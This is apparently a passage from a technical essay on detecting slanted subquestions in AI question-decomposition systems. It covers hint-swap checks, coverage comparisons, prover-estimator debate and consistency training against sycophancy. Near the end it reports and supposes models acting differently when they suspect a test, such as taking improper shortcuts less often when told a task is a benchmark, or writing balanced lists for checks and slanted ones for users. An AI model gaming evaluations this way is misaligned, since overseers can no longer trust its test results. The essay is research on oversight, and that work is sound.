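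A coder has to know what a child has already said to recognise that a question goes beyond it. A reviewer of subquestions likewise needs the earlier replies, although the answerer shouldn't see them. The reviewer can then tell that "Why did the lane reduce sales?" assumes the lane caused the drop, when the earlier reply was only that sales fell after the lane opened.

A written definition may not be enough to keep human reviewers accurate. *Errors in the identification of question types in investigative interviews of children* (Powell, Benson and colleagues, 2013) found that trainees who didn't practise coding became less accurate over time. A model doesn't lose accuracy through lack of practice, but a developer who changes the model or its prompt should retest it on questions that experts have already labelled.

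These agreement figures also don't show that the questions labelled as leading changed anyone's answer. Courtroom research offers some evidence of such an effect. *Question types, responsiveness* (Andrews, Lamb and Lyon, 2014) reports that suggestive questions drew more self-contradictions from child witnesses than any other type. But defence lawyers asked more of these questions than prosecutors did, and they were probably often trying to get a contradiction, so the wording may not be the only cause. To test for the effect in a language model, a developer could have experts label a few hundred subquestions, then reverse the wording of each and check whether the labels predict which replies change.

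Labels like these could also help train or guide a decomposer. *SparkMe*, an AI interviewer described by Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), plans its questions using a score that rewards covering the planned topics and finding new ones, and penalises length. The score has no penalty for leading wording, although its designers allow for extra terms. A decomposer with a similar score might learn to ask loaded questions if those questions got fuller replies. Adding such a penalty could help, but the decomposer might then learn to write leading questions that the reviewer misses.

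### Fair questions that still mislead

The two Mill Street subquestions that support the user would pass every check described here. "Did sales on Mill Street fall after the cycle lane opened?" assumes nothing in dispute, and neither does the question about whether shopkeepers report losing customers who used to drive. Reversing the wording shouldn't change the replies much if the answerer has the facts, and a trained coder would have no reason to call either one leading. But with the invented figures used earlier, a recomposer given only these two answers would put the user's view at 0.80, compared with 0.20 if it had all six.

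Stricter checks on wording could make such choices more common. If a developer rejects loaded subquestions and rewards the decomposer for reaching the user's answer, the decomposer can still reach it by asking fair questions about the lane and leaving out the supermarket. To catch this, a reviewer has to consider what else the decomposer could have asked, because a question about the shopkeepers' customers doesn't mention the supermarket.

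## Checking the set of subquestions as a whole

To find what a decomposer left out, a check has to compare the list of subquestions with something outside it. The table shows four ways to do this.

| Check | What the developer compares | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Changed hint | Lists written under different hints | Common for final answers, apparently untried on lists of subquestions |
| Predicted replies | The likely replies if the lane was to blame and if it wasn't | Proposal |
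| Coverage | The list and those of other decomposers | Proposal |
| Opposition | The list before and after an opponent adds to it | Some experiments with debate on other tasks, and proofs for one form of it |

### Changing the hint

The experiment proposed earlier, which switches the user's guess from the lane to the supermarket, can also serve as a routine check. A developer runs the decomposer many times with each hint and many times with none. A judge, who can be a person or a model, then reads the subquestion lists from the hinted runs one at a time, without the user's message or any replies, and guesses which hint the decomposer was given. A judge who guesses correctly only half the time has detected no slant.

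Suppose the supermarket subquestion is missing from 60% of the lists written under the lane hint and 20% of those written under the supermarket hint. A judge who guesses "lane" whenever it is missing will be right about 60% of the first group and 80% of the second, or 70% overall. In general, if $d$ is the largest difference that changing the hint makes to the probability of any feature of the list, then

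$$\text{best possible score} = \frac{1+d}{2}.$$

Here $d$ is at least 0.4. A real judge may overlook the most revealing feature, so a score near 50% can result from a poor judge as well as a fair decomposer. It can also result from using too few lists. With 100 lists per hint, someone guessing at random will usually score between 43% and 57%.

The runs without a hint show which subquestions the decomposer writes by default. If those lists look just like the ones written under the lane hint, the decomposer was probably already biased toward the lane, perhaps because the main question names it.

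A high score doesn't prove that the lists are unfair. A decomposer given a suspicion about the lane may write more subquestions about the lane to test that suspicion. The developer should also check the direction of the effect. Isolated answerers can answer every list from the same file of facts, and a recomposer that isn't given the hint can estimate how likely it is that the lane was to blame. If the estimates are higher on average for lists written under the lane hint, the hint has biased the outcome.

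Researchers already change hints to test their effect on a model's final answers. *Position* (2026) says that sycophancy is commonly measured by varying only the user's stated preference on a fixed task and measuring how far the output moves towards it. Asking the model what influenced it works badly. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models followed hints that appealed to their tendency to please 45.5% of the time, and acknowledged such hints only 43.6% of the time.

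The main weakness of this check is that, like the hint test, it detects only leanings that a hint can shift. For example, a decomposer that returned the same two supporting subquestions in every run would get a perfect score of 50%.

The developer can also use this idea to safeguard a single question with little extra work, by running the decomposer once with each hint and sending every distinct subquestion to the answerers. If one run leaves out something that counts against its hint, the other may well include it. Both runs could still miss an explanation that neither hint mentions, such as roadworks.

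### Predicting the replies

The second check asks whether the user could learn anything from the replies. For each subquestion, a separate run of a model estimates how probable each reply would be if the lane was the cause and if it wasn't. These are invented estimates for four subquestions about Mill Street.

| Subquestion | Reply that seems to blame the lane | Chance if the lane was to blame | Chance if it wasn't |
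|---|---|---|---|
| Do some drivers avoid Mill Street now? | Yes | 95% | 95% |
| Do any shopkeepers complain about the lane? | Yes | 95% | 80% |
| How much trade has Mill Street lost because of the lane? | An amount | 90% | 80% |
| Did sales also fall on similar streets without a lane? | No | 67% | 33% |

A list of only the first three subquestions should be flagged. If the estimates are independent, all three replies will seem to implicate the lane 81% of the time when it was to blame and 61% of the time when it wasn't. That is a likelihood ratio of only 1.34, which should raise a recomposer's probability that the lane was to blame from 0.50 to 0.57. A recomposer that doubled the odds for each reply would reach 0.89.

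A developer can measure these chances instead of asking a model to estimate them. The developer writes two short files of invented facts, one in which the lane caused the fall and one in which it didn't, and has the answerer use each file to answer every subquestion. If it gives an amount of lost trade from both files, the "how much" question is useless with that answerer. The method depends on realistic files, though, and whoever writes them decides which facts to include.

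By itself, this check would pass the two fair subquestions that support the user. Each is informative, because it gets a "yes" 67% of the time if the lane was to blame and 33% of the time if it wasn't. But the decomposer may have had the answers before it wrote the subquestions.

A further forecast, of the reply for Mill Street in particular, can reveal this if the first two figures describe a typical street. Someone with no specific information about Mill Street should expect a "yes" with a probability between 33% and 67%. A forecast of 95% means that the model has such information, whether or not it is correct. One confident forecast is harmless, but if the forecasts for every subquestion are confident and favour the lane, the decomposer may have chosen the subquestions for that reason. The evidence may also really be that one-sided, so the developer needs to find out what else the decomposer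 could have asked.

### Comparing with other decomposers

To check coverage, the developer gives the main question, without the user's guess, to several other decomposers and tells one of them to argue that the lane is not to blame. A separate model run groups all the subquestions by topic and lists the topics that the original decomposer missed. The original decomposer then has to add subquestions on those topics or explain why the topics don't matter.

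Comparing the list only with the main question would not be enough, because a list that matched Roy Dipta and Ferraro's 89% coverage score could still leave out the supermarket. The instruction to argue the other side has better support, because similar instructions made some search agents find much more of the opposing evidence.

How much the extra decomposers help depends on why the first one missed something. Suppose a decomposer asks about new supermarkets in 40% of runs. If every run is an independent chance, at least one of five decomposers will ask with probability

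$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92.$$

But the same 40% could arise in another way. For half of all such considerations, the model might never think to ask, and for the other half it might ask 80% of the time. The chance that five runs find a given consideration is then

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.2^5) \approx 0.50.$$

More runs of the same model would hardly raise that figure, but a decomposer built on a different model might, unless it overlooks the same things.

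The overlap between two decomposers' lists gives a rough estimate of how many topics both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Similarly, if two decomposers list six topics each and four topics appear on both lists, the estimated total is $6 \times 6 / 4 = 9$. Together they have found eight, so about one is missing. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent and that every topic is equally easy to think of. If both decomposers tend to miss the same topics, the estimate will be too low, so it's safer to treat it as a minimum.

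A decomposer could also pass the check with a subquestion that is on topic but misses the relevant fact. "Did a supermarket open on Mill Street?" is about supermarkets, but the true answer is "no" because the supermarket opened nearby, not on Mill Street itself. The comparison should therefore cover what each subquestion's answer would reveal as well as its topic.

The decomposer that argues the other side can cause the opposite problem. It might add five subquestions about the supermarket's opening hours, prices and car park, and a recomposer that counted each reply as separate evidence would underestimate the lane's effect. Someone still has to merge overlapping subquestions. The merged list also shows the recomposer which questions went unasked, so it can judge whether the omissions are suspicious.

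### Letting an opponent add subquestions

An opponent has a stronger incentive than an independent decomposer to find what is missing. In the simplest version, the opponent is a critic that reads the main question and the list of subquestions, then adds subquestions that might change the answer. Isolated answerers respond to the added subquestions, and the recomposer receives all the question-answer pairs without being told whether the decomposer or the critic wrote each subquestion.

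The limit on how many subquestions the critic can add greatly affects the recomposer's answer. If the decomposer has produced the two supporting subquestions about Mill Street, the critic must be able to add all four opposing ones to bring that answer down to the correct 0.20. Allowing each side the same number of subquestions favours the side with fewer facts behind it.

This idea comes from *debate*, in which two models argue for different answers and a person judges. One debater might claim that the lane caused the fall because sales began to drop after it opened. If the other challenges the date, the judge has to check only one month's sales figures. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) traces the formal version to a 2018 proposal and notes that experiments with language models as debaters and judges have given some positive signs.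 Those experiments tested whether judges reached correct answers, not whether opponents notice omitted subquestions.

A debater can cheat by using a word in two senses. For example, the debater might get a "yes" to "Has Mill Street lost trade?" because sales fell, then later treat that answer as showing that fewer people visit. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced *cross-examination* as a defence in *Writeup*. The opponent can question a copy of the debater that has seen the debate only up to the disputed point. If the opponent asks what "trade" meant, the copy can't adjust its answer to suit a later argument, because it doesn't know what that argument will be. In decomposition, a critic could ask what a subquestion meant by questioning a copy of the decomposer that hasn't seen any replies.

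Cross-examination doesn't help when the debater has been clear but nobody can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is, and splits the claim into many smaller ones, each stating that the number has no factor in a certain range. One of these must be false, but to show which, the opponent would have to find a factor, which could take far too long.

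#### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what the opponent has to do. One model, the *prover*, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only has to say how probable each one is. On Mill Street, one round might go like this:

1. The prover claims that the lane was the main cause of the fall. The estimator gives this a probability of 0.30.
2. The prover says whether that estimate is too high, too low or about right. It then offers three subclaims: the fall began after the lane opened, similar streets without a lane kept their trade, and nothing else explains the fall. A fixed rule says that the claim holds only if all three do.
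3. The estimator gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.29, which fits the 0.30 it gave before.
4. The prover gains if the new figure differs from the old one in the direction it predicted, and loses if the difference goes the other way.
5. The prover picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and splits that one in the next round. In the last round, human judgement settles the question.

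If the estimator had given each subclaim a probability of 0.9, the probability that all three were true would have been 0.73. A prover that had called 0.30 too low would then have gained in proportion to the difference, 0.43.

This defeats the argument about the secret primes. Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, and a 100% chance that one of them is false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little.

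The protocol guarantees that an honest prover can win against any estimator, however powerful, if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and splits the problem in a *stable* way. It also guarantees that an estimator with somewhat more computing power can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the subclaims are obfuscated and the split is unstable.

Stability limits how much errors in the subanswers can affect the conclusion. If each subanswer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is a fixed number. Suppose the conclusion that the lane wasn't to blame stands as long as at least three of the six Mill Street answers count against blaming the lane. Four do, so two of those four would have to be wrong to overturn it, and $\rho$ is 2. An argument that needs all six subclaims to be true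 has a $\rho$ of 6. If exactly one subclaim, chosen at random, is always wrong, each subclaim is wrong only a sixth of the time, but the argument always fails.

Rewards in each round are $\rho$ times as large as in the previous round, so that an honest prover can recover early losses when the estimator eventually contradicts itself or the human judge. With $d$ rounds, training needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful signal. For three rounds, that is about 8 debates when $\rho$ is 2 and 216 when $\rho$ is 6.

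It is too early to rely on these guarantees. They hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still be misled about Mill Street. They apply only if training brings both models close to an equilibrium of the game. If the only available argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol will reject it. The bound on the estimator's computing effort contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and 262,144 for six. Later work corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had used a faulty definition of stability. The paper reports no experiments with language models.

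For leading subquestions, the biggest gap in the theory is that it takes the rule for combining subclaims as given. In the example, the subclaim that nothing else explains the fall protects the user if a supermarket is omitted, and an estimator could give that subclaim a low probability without having identified a supermarket as a possible cause. If the rule required only the other two subclaims, the estimator could not add this one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks the back-and-forth of ordinary debate, and that debaters might hide information in the subclaims. A developer could combine the two approaches by letting a critic add subclaims before the estimator gives its probabilities, but nobody has proved that the guarantees would still hold.

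### What to show a human reviewer

People can make any of these comparisons, but what they see first may affect what they notice. A sensible procedure would first show a reviewer only the main question, without the user's guess, and ask them to write a few subquestions. The reviewer would then read the decomposer's list and mark what is missing. They would read the replies next, because whether a follow-up is fair or loaded can depend on what earlier answers established.

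Reviewers should see the final answer last, if at all. A reviewer who knows that the answer is "the lane" may find two subquestions about the lane natural, and one who dislikes that answer may object to a fair list. Hiding the answer has the small drawback that reviewers can't concentrate on omissions that would change it, but they can do that in a second pass, after writing down their first judgement.

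No published study seems to measure how often people, or models acting as critics, notice a missing subquestion. The nearest evidence is indirect. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) found that when hints pushed GPT-3.5 towards wrong answers on an exam-style test, 27.2% of all its responses contained biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported the answer. They suggest that human raters might find such reasoning hard to spot, but did not test this. A one-sided list of true answers would presumably be even harder to spot, because it contains no false step.

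A developer could measure this directly by taking lists that experts consider complete, deleting one important topic from half of them, and asking reviewers what is missing. Without the intact lists, a reviewer who always asked for more would score perfectly. Reviewers should also have to name the missing topic, because a comment like "Consider other causes" applies to almost any list about Mill Street and wouldn't prompt anyone to ask about the supermarket.

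### Training the decomposer to ignore hints

A developer can try to remove the effect of a hint instead of checking for it. In *consistency training*, a model learns to respond to a prompt with a hint as it would without one. Chua and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 reason about questions with no hint. They then added a hint towards a randomly chosen option and trained the model to give its original reasoning. This method requires a version of each question without the hint, but not the correct answers.

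On new sets of questions, the training cut the extra wrong answers caused by a user's suggestion from 23% to 3%. Across eight other kinds of bias not included in the training, the average fell from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% after training on similar material without hints. The training helped least with a bias towards options in a certain position and with prompts that contained an argument for the wrong answer. For those prompts, the rate fell only from 67% to 59%. This matters for decomposition because users often give reasons along with their guesses.

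GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but later work has extended the method. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller Gemma models. They compared the original method with one that matches the model's internal activations, and the two reduced sycophancy about equally well.

The training may teach models to discount hints without teaching them which hints to discount. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of the method on two small models. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The training worked well when the hint came before the answer options, as it had in training, but usually much less well when the hint came after them. Two of the four versions removed less than a tenth of the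 tendency to follow wrong hints when the hint was at the very end of the prompt. The Mill Street user gives their opinion after asking the question, where the training might work less well.

*Position* adds that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in models that researchers have deliberately made sycophantic. A developer should therefore measure the training's effect rather than assume it can only help.

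All this work concerns answers and reasoning. To apply it to decomposition, a developer would train the decomposer to write the same kind of list with and without the user's guess. Requiring the same text would be too strict, since a decomposer can word a fair list in many ways. One of the methods that Gupta and colleagues tested fits better, because it rewards a model for choosing the hinted option about as often with the hint as without it. A developer could similarly reward a decomposer for asking about the supermarket equally often whether or not the user blames the lane.

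Such a decomposer would still copy any slant in its unhinted lists. It would also do well on the changed-hint check because it is trained for that result, so passing would be weak evidence that it is fair. Hints in new wordings and positions would make a better test. If a user's remark includes evidence, such as the fact that customers with vans no longer come, the unhinted version of the prompt has to keep that evidence, or the decomposer will learn to ignore it.

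### When the decomposer suspects a test

A decomposer that recognises the changed-hint check might write balanced lists for the check and slanted ones for users. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute expected.

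A model can suspect a test without behaving any differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the evaluations, so a test can make a model look less safe than it is. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right.

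Claude Fable 5.2 may be more sensitive. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task that tempts models to take an improper shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

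Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests that the changed-hint check is most likely to fail when the decomposer can infer its purpose. The hint "I think the answer is the lane" closely resembles those in published sycophancy tests. The developer would do better to take real messages in which users blame something and change only what they blame.

A developer can also look for slant in lists that the decomposer has already written for real users, where its behaviour can't be a response to being tested. The judge first guesses each user's opinion from the main question alone, then guesses again after reading the list. If its accuracy rises, for example from 70% to 85%, the lists contain information about the users' opinions that the questions didn't. The developer should use only messages in which users stated an opinion without giving evidence, since a decomposer ought to ask different subquestions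 when a user has given it new facts.
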